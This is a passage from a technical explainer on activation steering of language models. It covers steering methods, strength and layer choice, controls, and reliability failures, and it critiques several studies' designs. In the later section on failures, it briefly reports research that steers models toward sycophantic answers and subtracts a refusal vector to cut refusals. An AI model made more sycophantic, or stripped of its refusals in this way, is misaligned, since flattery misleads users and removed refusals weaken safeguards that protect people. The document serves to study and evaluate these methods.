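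They also compared the eigenvectors with two existing methods. BoostStep splits a solution into steps and looks up similar worked steps before writing each one. MathNeuro finds neurons that are active on mathematics and amplifies them. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Method | GSM8K | MATH levels 3 and 4 | MMLU high-school maths | MathOAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Llama3-8B | unsteered | 82.67 | 78.11 | 72.96 | 78.60 |
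| | BoostStep | 79.33 | 77.25 | 71.11 | 78.80 |
| | MathNeuro | 84.67 | 78.54 | 68.89 | 76.00 |
| | SAE feature | 85.67 | 79.83 | 76.30 | 83.40 |
| | eigenvector | 85.67 | 82.83 | 78.15 | 83.00 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen-1.5B | unsteered | 70.00 | 65.24 | 65.56 | 74.20 |
| | BoostStep | 67.33 | 66.09 | 63.70 | 73.40 |
| | MathNeuro | 72.66 | 66.09 | 63.33 | 73.00 |
| | eigenvector | 74.00 | 69.10 | 66.67 | 77.00 |
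| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | unsteered | 60.33 | 21.46 | 24.81 | 30.20 |
| | SAE feature | 62.67 | 21.46 | 27.04 | 32.80 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | unsteered | 88.00 | 51.07 | 51.11 | 60.20 |
| | SAE feature | 90.67 | 50.64 | 52.22 | 62.60 |

The eigenvector raised accuracy in all eight comparisons with the unsteered model, by 1.1 to 5.2 points. The SAE feature raised it in ten of twelve, left one score unchanged and lowered one by less than half a point. When both were tested on the same model, they tied on GSM8K, the eigenvector led by 3.0 points on MATH and 1.9 on MMLU, and the SAE feature led by 0.4 on MathOAI.

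The percentages imply 233 questions for MATH and 270 for MMLU, so the eigenvector's lead over the SAE is seven answers on one test and five on the other. Li and colleagues suggest that the eigenvector does better because SAEs learn from huge general datasets, which may add noise to their features, but a lead this small hardly needs an explanation.

### Chance and selection

The gains over the unsteered model are small enough that chance could matter too. A score of 82.67% on 300 questions has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and the 3-point gain on GSM8K is nine questions. Since both runs use the same questions, the number of answers that change is a better basis for estimating the noise in the gain. Suppose a useless vector changes the outcome on 30 questions, and each change is as likely to help as to hurt. The net change then has a standard error of √30 questions, or 1.8 points, and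 the best of ten such vectors would gain 2.8 points on average.

Li and colleagues chose among ten eigenvectors, several strengths and possibly both signs. They say they used only 300 GSM8K questions to speed up the search for good features and settings, and they describe no separate questions for that search. They also took the source texts from MathOAI, one of the four tests. This overlap could be wider, because other researchers use the name MATH-OAI for the 500 problems of MATH-500. The overlap is probably a smaller problem than the search, since one vector averaged from 100 problems can hardly store their answers, while picking the best of many settings on the test questions reliably produces a gain.

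The subset adds some uncertainty. Li and colleagues consider it representative of the full GSM8K test, and it is for three of the models, but Llama 3.1 8B's unsteered accuracy was 60.33% on the subset and 54.74% on all 1,319 questions. That difference is more than twice the gain from steering.

The strength of 0.5 is also puzzlingly small. In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) steered the related model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at the same layer with an SAE feature for the Eiffel Tower. When asked "Who are you?", the model presented itself as a large metal structure at a strength of 8 and produced gibberish at 11. When asked for business ideas, it showed no obvious effect at 8, but steering worked at 11. The best strength was around half the length of a typical activation, which would make that length roughly 16. A strength of 0.5 along a unit vector would be only about 3% of that.

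A vector that small might still improve reasoning, since Louapre wanted the model to keep bringing up a landmark and Li and colleagues only wanted it to calculate better. It is harder to see why they warned against larger values. Perhaps their code multiplies the vector by something missing from the printed equation, such as the activation's length, in which case 0.5 would agree well with Louapre's finding. Anyone who repeats the experiment should compare the length of αu with that of h before trusting the 0.5 figure.

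If the vector is that small, a random vector is an essential control. A reasoning model writes thousands of tokens per answer, and a slight push can change an early word, after which the rest of the solution may be different. Some answers will change from wrong to right and others from right to wrong, whatever the vector represents. Li and colleagues report no results for a random vector or for the difference in means, although computing δ̄ from A takes one line of code.

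The two methods they did compare against had less favourable settings. To save time, they limited BoostStep to ten steps of 200 tokens, or 2,000 tokens in total, while the steered model could write 2,500 to 3,500. They ran MathNeuro with one fixed setting. All the models generated text with a repetition penalty of 1.2, which makes tokens less likely once they have appeared. Arithmetic has to repeat digits, so the penalty may have lowered the unsteered scores and left more room for improvement. La Cava and Tagarelli's unsteered Llama 3.1 8B scored 72% on their sample of GSM8K, well above the 60% in this study.

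### Longer answers

Li and colleagues measured how steering with SAE features affected answer length on the quarter of questions that the unsteered model had answered most briefly. The steered answers were longer on every test, especially for Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers interpret the extra text as more and deeper reasoning.

Longer answers can help because the model checks its work, but checking can also make a correct solution worse. In one example, a machine fires 175 tennis balls at Ralph, who hits two fifths of the first 100 and a third of the other 75, so he misses 110. Unsteered, Llama added the 60 misses from the first batch to the 25 hits from the second and answered 85. The steered model correctly counted 65 hits and answered 110. It then wrote that it had made a mistake and that Ralph had missed half of the last 75 balls, and changed its answer to 109. It got back to 110 only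 by luck, through sums such as 165 − 55 that correspond to nothing in the question.

The verbal texts may explain the length of the responses. GPT-4.1 was told to fill those texts with words like "however" and "wait", so a vector pointing towards them could make the model write such words more often, and each one can lead the model to check its work again. If so, a vector computed from texts with and without "wait" might work just as well, even if the texts contained no mathematics.

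Li and colleagues also found that adding an eigenvector made the next layer attend more to tokens that stand for mathematical expressions, and made several SAE features for mathematics more active on words such as "lengths" and "height". These results support the idea that the eigenvectors are related to mathematics. They are weaker evidence of a link to reasoning, since any vector that overlaps with a mathematics feature will tend to raise that feature's value.

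### Contrastive covariance subspaces

Picking a single eigenvector discards the other nine, even if the behaviour is spread over several of them. Contrastive covariance steering, a method from Xenos and colleagues, keeps up to a few dozen dimensions and uses them to clean the mean difference. It also requires texts for other concepts, to identify directions that vary for reasons unrelated to the target.

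They first average the activations for each concept and take the average of those averages, the grand mean. Let m be the target's average minus the grand mean. For each concept c they then compute a scatter matrix S_c, the average of ggᵀ over its texts, where g is an activation minus the grand mean. It splits into a covariance and an outer product of averages, as AAᵀ did. The matrix that matters is

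B = S_target − r × (average of S_c over the other concepts)

The number r sets how heavily to penalise variation that the other concepts show. The top k eigenvectors of B are directions along which the target's activations spread out and the others' do not. Projecting m onto them gives the steering vector, so steering still adds only one vector. The sign does not need to be chosen separately, because a projection of m can never point away from m.

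The researcher with formal replies that were also longer shows what this can do. Her mean difference was 3F + 4L, or 0.6F + 0.8L at length one, where F is formality and L is length. Let that be m, and suppose that her formal replies have a variance of 1 along each direction. Texts for the other concepts have a scatter of 1 along F but 30 along L, since they come in all lengths. With r = 1 and k = 1,

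B = [10, 12; 12, 17] − [1, 0; 0, 30] = [9, 12; 12, −13]

where a semicolon starts a new row. The top eigenvector is about 0.92F + 0.40L, so length now contributes less than half as much as formality. With r = 3 the result is 0.99F + 0.15L. She gets rid of most of the padding without having to notice that length was the problem, provided that the other texts vary in length. If they were all equally long, the method would leave the direction as it was or even make it worse.

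To test this, Xenos and colleagues introduced a confound by drawing about 90% of the training examples for each of ten AxBench concepts from a single topic. Without projection, the vector m had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the topic direction, and its score fell from 0.565 with balanced topics to 0.306. With projection, the similarity was 0.07 and the score was 0.543, which is 88% of the method's score on balanced data. Removing the topic direction by hand, which requires topic labels, gave a score of 0.583.

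The main experiment used ordinary data, three models and four benchmarks. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B:

| Method | Truthfulness (0 to 100) | AxBench (0 to 2) | Personality (0 to 100) | Emotion (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 79.5 | 0.17 | 60.7 | 23.2 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 71.9 | 1.03 | 70.4 | 76.7 |
| Difference in means | 84.8 | 0.48 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| Top eigenvector | 79.9 | 0.44 | 75.8 | 78.4 |
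| Contrastive covariance, k = 32 and r = 1 | 89.3 | 0.70 | 76.5 | 88.7 |
| Contrastive covariance, tuned | 92.2 | 0.84 | 82.4 | 89.4 |

The tuned version did better than every other steering method on all three models and all four benchmarks, though an instruction in the prompt still worked best on AxBench. The version with fixed k and r is a fairer comparison with difference in means, which has no such settings to tune. On Gemma, this fixed version scored far higher than difference in means on AxBench and emotions and slightly lower on personality. For every method, Xenos and colleagues chose the strength that scored highest on the same prompts used for evaluation, so all the steered scores are probably somewhat too high. In a study covering five methods, 23 human raters produced the same ranking as the judge model.

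The method also remained more effective over long conversations. On Qwen3-8B, the share of replies that were both readable and about the right concept fell from 93% to 80% over 20 turns. With the top eigenvector, it fell from 15% to 2%, and with difference in means, it fell from 36% to 10% as the model began to repeat itself.

Five to ten other concepts provided most of the benefit. Scores peaked at around 20 concepts and were lower with 50, perhaps because a pool that large includes concepts related to the target, and the method then removes the directions they share with it. Anyone with only one behaviour and its opposite has no such pool. The method also needs enough texts per concept to estimate the scatter matrices.

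### Conceptors

Conceptors avoid choosing a number of dimensions by keeping all of them to different degrees. Ilias Triantafyllopoulos and co-authors applied them to steering in 2026, in work that Xenos and colleagues describe as treating each concept as a subspace with several dimensions. In the standard definition, R is the average of hhᵀ over texts with the concept, and the conceptor is the matrix

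M = R(R + a⁻²I)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix and a is a setting called the aperture. Multiplying an activation by M keeps a fraction ρ/(ρ + a⁻²) of its component along each eigenvector of R, where ρ is the eigenvalue. With a = 1, a direction with an eigenvalue of 9 keeps 90% of its component, and one with an eigenvalue of 0.1 keeps 9%. A larger aperture keeps more of everything.

This is a softer filter than a projection, which keeps either all of a component or none of it. However, it needs far more data than a single direction does. With 200 recorded activations of 4,096 entries each, at least 3,896 of the eigenvalues are zero, so multiplying by M would erase the activation along those dimensions, including any information there about the user's question.

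## Adding the direction: layer, token position and strength

After computing a direction, the researcher has to choose how to edit the activations, at which layer and tokens, and how strongly. These choices can matter as much as the direction itself. Depending on them, the same vector can leave a reply unchanged, make it more formal or turn it into gibberish.

### Four ways to edit an activation

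Let h be the activation, v the direction scaled to length one, and a = h·v the component of h along v. The usual edits differ in how they change a.

| Edit | Formula | New component along v |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | h′ = h + αv | a + α |
| Removal | h′ = h − av | 0 |
| Setting a value | h′ = h + (t − a)v | t |
| Rotation | h′ = ‖h‖(γv + √(1 − γ²) w) | γ‖h‖ |

In the last row, w is the part of h perpendicular to v, scaled to length one, and γ is the cosine of the target angle between h′ and v. The first three edits don't change the perpendicular part, but rotation rescales it so that the activation keeps its length.

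Addition suits behaviours that come in degrees, such as formality. Stolfo and colleagues used it to control answer length, trying several strengths. For output formats and languages, they instead set the component along v to a target t, because a reply is either valid JSON or not. They chose t as the average component on requests that include the instruction. Suppose formal texts have an average component of 26 along v, and two tokens of a casual reply have components of 18 and 24. Addition with α = 6 raises these to 24 and 30. Setting the component to 26 adds 8 to the first and 2 to the second, much as fixing a feature's value does with an SAE.

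Removal is for suppressing a behaviour or testing whether the model depends on the direction. Jalal-Kamali studied requests that Llama 3.3 70B often met with a clarifying question. Removing the direction for this behaviour cut the number of such questions from 21 to 9 on one set of 50 requests and from 23 to 5 on another. The edit ran at all 80 layers because later layers can write the component back if it is removed at only one. Removal sets the component along v to zero, which is not always a neutral value. If casual texts average 20 along v, removal pushes every token far below ordinary casual text, and setting the value to 20 would be gentler.

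Rotation gives every token the same angle to v, whatever the length of its activation.

### Strength as an angle

Take an activation of length 100 and a direction perpendicular to it. Addition then turns the activation by the angle whose tangent is α/100:

| α | Angle turned | New length | Share of the original after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6° | 100.5 | 0.995 |
| 50 | 27° | 112 | 0.89 |
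| 100 | 45° | 141 | 0.71 |
| 200 | 63° | 224 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 84° | 1,005 | 0.10 |

The last column matters because each later block normalises its input to a roughly fixed length, so it responds mainly to the activation's angle. The first 100 units of strength turn the activation by 45°, the next 100 by only 18°, and another 800 by 21°. By then, the original activation, which holds the user's question, the grammar of the sentence and everything else, has shrunk to a tenth of the next block's input. The outputs of later blocks don't grow with α, so a very long steering vector outweighs them too.

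A strength is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the length of the activations. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025), a study of tense and aspect, found that this length differs between models and grows from layer to layer. A strength of 12 would turn the activation in the table by 7°. At layer 40 of Llama 3.3 70B, where Jalal-Kamali measured a median length of 12.1, the same strength turns an activation of that length by 45° if it is perpendicular to the direction.

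In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) tested whether an activation's length carries any information about the concept. They trained probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity on seven models. Probes on activations rescaled to length one were about as accurate as probes on the originals, while probes given only the length did little better than chance.

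The activations' length still affected how well the steered model wrote. In a comparison of rotation with addition, α was chosen for each token so that both methods reached the same angle. At a cosine of 0.7, or about 46°, rotation raised perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text) far more than addition did. Making the rotated activations 20% longer cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and changed the scores for the target behaviour by at most about 2.5 percentage points.

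In the example above, adding the direction until the cosine reaches 0.7 leaves the perpendicular part at 100, whereas rotating to the same cosine shrinks it to 71. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that the smaller perpendicular part can carry less of the rest of the text's meaning. Another possible reason is that later layers' outputs change the direction of a short activation more easily than that of a long one. Length can't be the whole explanation, because with a single fixed α for all tokens, rescaling the steered activation to its original length made little difference. All these tests steered at one depth, three quarters of the way through the network.

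### From no effect to nonsense

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explain the effect of α with a simplified language model that has no layers after the edit. In that model, steering with a difference in means changes the probability of each next token z according to

p_α(z) ∝ p(z) · exp(αM(z))

Here p(z) is the unsteered probability, and M(z) measures on a log scale how much more likely z is in contexts with the concept than in contexts without it. Suppose a researcher steers towards joy while the model is continuing "The party was". The candidates are "long", "fun" and "joyous", with M equal to 0, 2 and 3.

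| α | "long" | "fun" | "joyous" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.94 |

As the steering strength increases, the probability of "fun" rises and then falls as "joyous" overtakes it, even though "fun" belongs to the concept. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most tokens follow this pattern and that tokens outside the concept peak earlier than tokens inside it. Many joyful words are likely at moderate strengths, but only the tokens with the largest M remain likely at high strengths, which helps explain the repetition.

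They also prove that for small α the average prediction error grows with α², so doubling α roughly quadruples the added error. The probability of the concept typically grows in proportion to α at first. Their conclusion that steering always harms prediction follows almost directly from assuming that the unsteered model predicts its training data perfectly, since any change can then only make it worse. The better evidence is that they found the same U-shaped error curve around α = 0 in real models, on a million tokens of web text.

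Because a real transformer applies normalisation, as α grows the output depends less on the prompt and approaches what the direction alone would produce. At a strength of 200, the most likely next tokens included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" for the joy direction, and "algebra", "geometric" and "Pythagorean" for the mathematics direction.

To measure the effect on whole replies, the team sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every strength and had a judge model decide whether the concept was present. The share of completions containing the concept usually followed an S-shaped curve as strength increased. For some concepts and layers the share dipped, because punctuation became the most likely token and the text degenerated. A judge that looks only for the concept may also pass a reply that repeats "happiness" forty times, so a second score for readability is needed to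 see where useful steering ends. Random sampling does not reliably fix the repetition, as *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* found no consistent improvement from it.

Jalal-Kamali's test on clarifying questions shows the middle of such a curve:

| α | −12 | −6 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that ask for clarification | 0% | 4% | 16% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 86% |

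Adding the vector raised the rate from 40% in the unsteered model to 86%. The headline change from 0% to 86% compares the two extremes. The replies stayed fluent at a strength of 12, a turn of about 45°, whereas Louapre's Eiffel Tower feature could produce gibberish at a smaller angle. The angle at which the output breaks down is therefore not the same for every model and direction.

### Choosing the layer

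The vector should be added at a layer where the model already represents the behaviour and enough later layers remain to use it, which is probably why middle layers often work best. Near the output, adding v does little more than raise the scores of particular tokens, and few attention blocks remain to carry the change into the rest of the sentence. Taimeskhanov and colleagues saw token probabilities rise and fall even when they steered early layers, but steering middle to late layers favoured words that matched the concept better.

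Probe accuracy only narrows the choice of layer. Jalal-Kamali's probe for clarifying questions scored 0.74 (chance is 0.5) at layer 20 and between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76. Steering at layer 40 left half the network's layers to process the added vector, while steering at layer 76 would have left only a few.

The usual way to choose the layer is to sweep over layers on held-out prompts. In *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026) plotted the model's preference for one of two answers against the steering strength α at each layer, fitted a line, and chose the layer with the steepest average slope. This takes little compute because it doesn't require generating text, but a layer that shifts the preference between two answers may not be the best one for steering a whole paragraph.

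A sweep that uses the same α at every layer favours early layers, because activations there are shorter and the same vector changes their direction more. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) avoids this by setting the strength as a fraction of each layer's average activation length, and tests eight fractions from 0.05 to 0.5 at each of 28 layers. Steering worked best in the middle layers at moderate to high strengths, although a judge model rated the text less coherent at high strengths.

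Adding the vector at one layer is usually enough, because the residual stream carries it to later layers. Adding 10 units at each of ten neighbouring layers puts up to 100 units into the stream, so a strength that works at one layer can ruin the generated text when used at all ten.

### Choosing the tokens

The token positions steered vary widely between studies. Stolfo and colleagues steer every position, because models tend to follow instructions less closely as they generate more text. Adarsh and colleagues add the vector at each generated token. Taimeskhanov and colleagues add it throughout the prompt, and separately test adding it at the last token alone.

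Adding the direction at the prompt's tokens changes how the model represents the user's question, and every later token can attend to those changed activations. The researcher can instead add it only at each new token of the reply, which leaves the representation of the question unchanged. This seems safer for formality, because she wants a formal answer to the same question about a library card. Her code should also add the direction at the last token of the prompt, since the activation there determines the first word of the reply.

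It is sensible to leave out the first token of the prompt when adding the direction. Aparin and Gaintseva found that its activation has an unusual length in Llama and Qwen models. Many later tokens also attend to it regardless of its content.

### Strength that depends on the input

A fixed α overshoots on tokens that already show the behaviour and may do too little on others. Setting a value corrects this in both directions. A one-sided version acts only on activations that fall short of a threshold τ:

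h′ = h + max(0, τ − h·v) v

*DIAL* (2026) builds on this rule with a trained network of about 20 million weights, which chooses a direction and a threshold for each token and mixes the result with a rotation. *DIAL* argues that a larger α does not reliably produce a proportionate change because ordinary steering vectors come from examples that either follow an instruction or ignore it, with no levels in between. *DIAL* trains on several levels of adherence and gets concept scores that rise steadily with the chosen level, but it requires training a network instead of only computing averages.

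Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, choose the largest α that keeps the activation within the range normal for texts with the behaviour. The method has four steps:

1. Record activations at the last token of prompts where the model shows the behaviour and of prompts where it doesn't, and compute the difference in means at each layer.
2. Reduce the activations to the principal components that hold 40% of their variance. Measure distance from the positive average with the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a deviation as larger if activations rarely vary in that direction.
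3. Set the limit so that 95% of the positive examples lie inside it.
4. At each token, solve a quadratic equation for the α that takes the activation to the far edge of this region. If the line along v misses the region, use the α that comes closest to it.

The method steers only at layers where the direction separates the two sets with an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) above 0.7. If only formality varied, with formal texts averaging 26 along v and a standard deviation of 3, the far edge would be at about 32. The tokens at 18 and 24 would get strengths of 14 and 8 to reach it. This is a stronger push than Stolfo and colleagues use, since they move activations only to the average. When activations vary in several dimensions, one that is already unusual in some other respect gets a weaker push.

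Vogels and colleagues compared the method with fixed multiples of the raw difference and with MERA, a 2025 method by Anna Hedström and co-authors that raises the component to a threshold. A positive score is the share of unwanted answers that steering corrected, and a negative score is the share of good answers that it spoiled. Averaging their results over six models gives:

| Strength | Score, one-token answers | Score, free text | Perplexity, free text |
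|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 0.38 | 0.55 | 4.7 |
| MERA | 0.32 | 0.18 | 7.7 |
| Fixed at 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 4.6 |
| Fixed at 1 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 4.3 |

In free text, the adaptive method corrected far more answers than either fixed strength, with only slightly higher perplexity, but it also steered more strongly. On Gemma 2 2B, its average strength over all layers and tokens was between 0.12 and 0.33, depending on the dataset. The average was 0.08 for the vector fixed at strength 1, which apparently acted at only a few layers. On refusal, where the averages were closest (0.12 and 0.08), the adaptive method scored 0.92 and the fixed vector 0.93 on that model. The adaptive method's larger leads came on the two datasets where it steered much more strongly than the fixed vector.

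Part of the gain may therefore come from steering more layers. A fairer baseline would use the same layers and the same average strength with a constant α. Raising the fixed multiple from 1 to 1.5 lowered the free-text score, so more strength alone is not enough. MERA's poor result is also hard to interpret, because Vogels and colleagues set its threshold on a dataset of spam messages and then used that threshold for unrelated behaviours.

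Other designs reduce the strength for different reasons. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) turns steering off when a prompt is unlike any of the examples behind the direction, which seems wise if users may ask about anything. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) uses a method from industrial control that corrects the current error, the accumulated error and the trend to reach a target without overshooting. For a first experiment, setting a value is probably enough, since it adapts to each token and needs only one extra average.

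### A selection procedure

With several layers, strengths and token positions to choose from, the best score on the test questions will be partly luck. Stolfo and colleagues built separate prompts for computing vectors and choosing layers. The researcher with the formality vector could proceed as follows:

1. Divide the material into three parts before running anything: texts for computing the direction, validation prompts for choosing settings, and test prompts. Keep versions of the same question in the same part.
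2. Measure the average activation length at about five layers between a third and two thirds of the way through the network.
3. At each layer, try strengths of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 times that length on the validation prompts. Score every reply for formality and, separately, for readability and for answering the question.
4. Discard the settings that fall below a quality limit chosen in advance. Of the rest, take the one with the most formal replies, and prefer the lower strength if two are close.
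5. Run that setting once on the test prompts, together with the controls.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues similarly recommend first finding the strength at which the output collapses, then searching below it for the strongest effect that keeps the loss of quality within a set limit. If no setting does better than the unsteered model on the validation prompts, the right choice is not to steer.

If one direction has a larger effect than another, it may be because it damaged the text more. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) therefore compares the behaviour at a fixed level of coherence, using binary search to find the α that gives this level for each method. The search works as long as coherence falls steadily with α. Matching the angle would also remove differences in scale, but two vectors at the same angle can harm the text by different amounts.

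### Controls

The simplest control is to run the steering code with α = 0. The output should match the ordinary model's, and any difference comes from the software or the judge. Jalal-Kamali needed this check because the original replies came from a commercial server and the steered ones from a local copy of the model. The server's replies and the local copy's unsteered replies received the same label on 48 of 50 requests.

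Adding a random vector of the same length tests whether any vector of that length would have the same effect. In thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the activation, so the angles calculated for a perpendicular direction apply to it almost exactly. A single random vector can mislead, so five or ten are better. The control also has to use the same edit as the experiment. Jalal-Kamali tested a random direction only by removing it, which barely changed the rate of clarifying questions. But in 8,192 dimensions, the component along a random direction is typically only about 1% as long as the activation, so removing it changes the activation very little. Adding a random vector of length 12 would have been a much harder test.

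Shuffling the labels gives a stricter comparison than a random vector. The researcher assigns "formal" and "casual" to her texts at random, recomputes the difference in means and scales it to the length of the real steering vector. Without scaling, the shuffled vector would be much shorter, because the differences mostly cancel. It is more likely than a random vector to change the text, because it points along directions in which activations naturally vary, such as topic. The probability that the real vector produces more formal replies than all of 19 shuffled ones by chance is 1 in 20.

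## When a computed direction fails or does damage

A direction that beats every control on average can still push the model the wrong way on some inputs. It can also make the model worse at other tasks or change behaviour unrelated to the concept. Some of these failures occur because the direction was estimated poorly, from too few texts or from texts that differed in more than the behaviour, and more or better texts can fix them. Others occur because one fixed vector doesn't suit every input, and more texts of the same kind won't fix those.

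### Inputs on which steering reverses

In 2024, Daniel Tan and co-authors published the first systematic study of this problem, *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They measured the effect of steering on each question separately. The model's preference for the answer that shows the behaviour is the difference between the two answers' scores before the softmax, and the slope of that preference against α is the question's steerability. Adarsh and colleagues later averaged this slope to choose a layer. A negative slope means that adding the vector pushes the model away from the behaviour on that question. Steerability varied widely with the model, the dataset and the individual question, and some questions had negative slopes.

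Steering can have a positive average effect and still reverse on many inputs. For example, if the slopes across inputs follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, steering reverses on 31% of the inputs.

A steering vector can have the opposite of its intended effect when the topic changes. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) tested contrastive activation addition on four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For sycophancy, vectors computed from questions about language-processing research were tested on questions about politics, and vice versa. In 14 of 16 combinations of model, topic and sign (adding or subtracting the vector), the probability of the sycophantic answer moved the intended way on the new topic, and in nine of them the effect was statistically clear. But subtracting the research vector from Mistral 7B lowered the probability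 by 0.037 on research questions and raised it by 0.026 on political ones. On Llama 2 7B Chat, subtracting the research vector lowered it by 0.132 on research questions but by only 0.008 on political ones.

Raj also steered free text, with layers and strengths that he had chosen on multiple-choice questions. A judge model rated the replies to 24 prompts per behaviour from 0 to 4:

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | Unsteered | Vector added |
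|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Raj found that only the sycophancy vector worked both when added and when subtracted. The hallucination vector increased invented content either way, perhaps because any strong steering makes the model less accurate. Nobody checked the judge against human ratings, and the small drop in refusals after adding the refusal vector could be noise. Still, the pattern agrees with what Pres and colleagues found for vectors from multiple-choice pairs.

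### Predicting where a direction will work

Braun relates reliability to the geometry of the source activations. One useful number is how well the pairwise differences δ_i agree with their average δ̄:

agreement = (1/N) Σ_i (δ_i·δ̄) / (‖δ_i‖ ‖δ̄‖)

The other is how far apart the two classes lie along the direction v:

separation = (mean(v·h⁺) − mean(v·h⁻)) / √((s₊² + s₋²)/2)

Here s₊ and s₋ are the standard deviations of v·h within each class. In the earlier two-dimensional example of formal and casual replies, the separation along the mean difference is 1.24, which corresponds to a threshold accuracy of 73%. Braun found that steering works better on datasets where the pairwise differences point in similar directions and the two classes are further apart. A researcher can compute both measures from activations she has already recorded, before she steers anything.

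Billa (2026) proposes other predictors of success, including the model's sensitivity to perturbations and the accuracy of the logit lens. The logit lens converts a middle layer's activation directly into next-token scores, as if it came from the last layer.

Low agreement can have two causes, which call for different remedies. The first is random noise. In the earlier model, with a true vector of length 1 and noise of length 5 in each pair, 400 pairs give an accurate average, but the agreement stays near 0.2 however many she collects. If the noise is unrelated to the behaviour, the direction may still work well. With few pairs, the formula overstates the agreement, because each δ_i is part of δ̄. With one pair, the agreement is always 1, so it is better to compare new pairs with the average of the old ones.

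The second cause is that the model represents the behaviour differently in different contexts. Suppose the difference between formal and casual text is (1, 2) in 80% of the pairs, which are emails, and (1, −2) in the rest, which are legal notices. The mean difference is (1, 1.2). Suppose also that later layers read formality along (1, 2) in an email and along (1, −2) in a notice. Adding the mean difference then changes the reading by

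1 + 2 × 1.2 = 3.4 in an email

1 − 2 × 1.2 = −1.4 in a notice

The vector makes emails more formal and notices less formal. The average effect is positive, as Belrose's theorem requires, and the agreement is a respectable 0.70. Ten times as many pairs in the same proportions would give the same vector. The researcher would notice the problem if she looked at the individual cosines, which are all about −0.4 for the notices. She could then compute a separate direction for each kind of text.

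Agreement between pairs also affects the shuffled-label control, in which Raj randomly swapped the labels within each pair. The real vector had a larger effect than 97.5% of the shuffled vectors in 72.5% of his 109 settings, and a larger effect than 97.5% of random directions in about 96% of them. Shuffling leaves some of the true direction, with a random sign, and rescaling magnifies it. The typical cosine similarity between a shuffled vector and the true one is about 0.2 with noise of length 5 and about 0.7 with noise of length 1. If the pairs agree well, some shuffled vectors are nearly the same as the real one, so failing to beat all of them is weak evidence against the real vector.

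A direction estimated from a small dataset can be unreliable. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) computed difference in means from five random sets of 24 texts for each of 50 concepts and scored replies from 0 to 2, as AxBench does. On Gemma 2 2B, steering raised the score by 0.027 on average, but the typical standard deviation between the five sets was 0.039, so the choice of texts could decide whether steering helped at all. An SAE feature doesn't have this variation because it requires no texts once chosen, but its gain on this model was just as small.

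### Losses in ability

Raj's main question was how strongly one can steer before the model gets noticeably worse at other things. For each of seven behaviours he first chose the layer, using validation questions about the behaviour alone. He then chose the strength α with the largest effect on the behaviour, subject to

L_k(α) ≥ −ε for every benchmark k

where L_k(α) is the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy on benchmark k, and ε is the loss he was prepared to accept. The benchmarks were MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, which test academic knowledge, school science and common sense. He fixed each setting before testing it on new questions of both kinds.

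The behavioural effects were nearly the same on the new questions (0.124) as on the validation questions (0.125), but the limits on lost accuracy held less reliably. With a limit of one percentage point, the best strength was zero in 32 of 56 cases, and only 9 of the other 24 settings both changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit on new questions. With a limit of three points, 40 of 55 settings did both, and with five points, 43 of 56 did.

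Raj acknowledges that the poor result with a one-point allowance is partly due to sample size. Suppose a vector changes one answer in twenty on a benchmark of 1,500 questions, half for the better and half for the worse. The true loss is zero, but the confidence interval includes losses of up to about 1.1 points, so the setting would usually fail. A three-point allowance is more informative with benchmarks of this size.

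Raj then tested the settings chosen under the three-point limit on tasks the limit didn't cover. Accuracy on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, fell by 10.2 points on average, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6%. He used only 64 GSM8K questions, so the drop in accuracy was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases, but an average loss of that size is still worrying. The rise in perplexity correlated closely with the length of the steering vector relative to the activations (rank correlation 0.82).

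Steering probably harms mathematics more than multiple-choice performance because the model has to write out a solution. A multiple-choice test has a single steered answer token, whereas a solution can have hundreds, and one mistake can spoil it. If steering caused an error at one token in a thousand, about 14% of 150-token solutions would contain one. Long replies can also fail to end, which multiple-choice tests can't detect. When Raj subtracted the refusal vector from Llama 3.1 8B, 7 of 24 replies were still running after 4,096 tokens.

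A loss limit helps, but it only protects the abilities that the benchmarks test. Someone who wants a formal assistant that can also do arithmetic should include worked arithmetic in the benchmarks.

### What different methods cost

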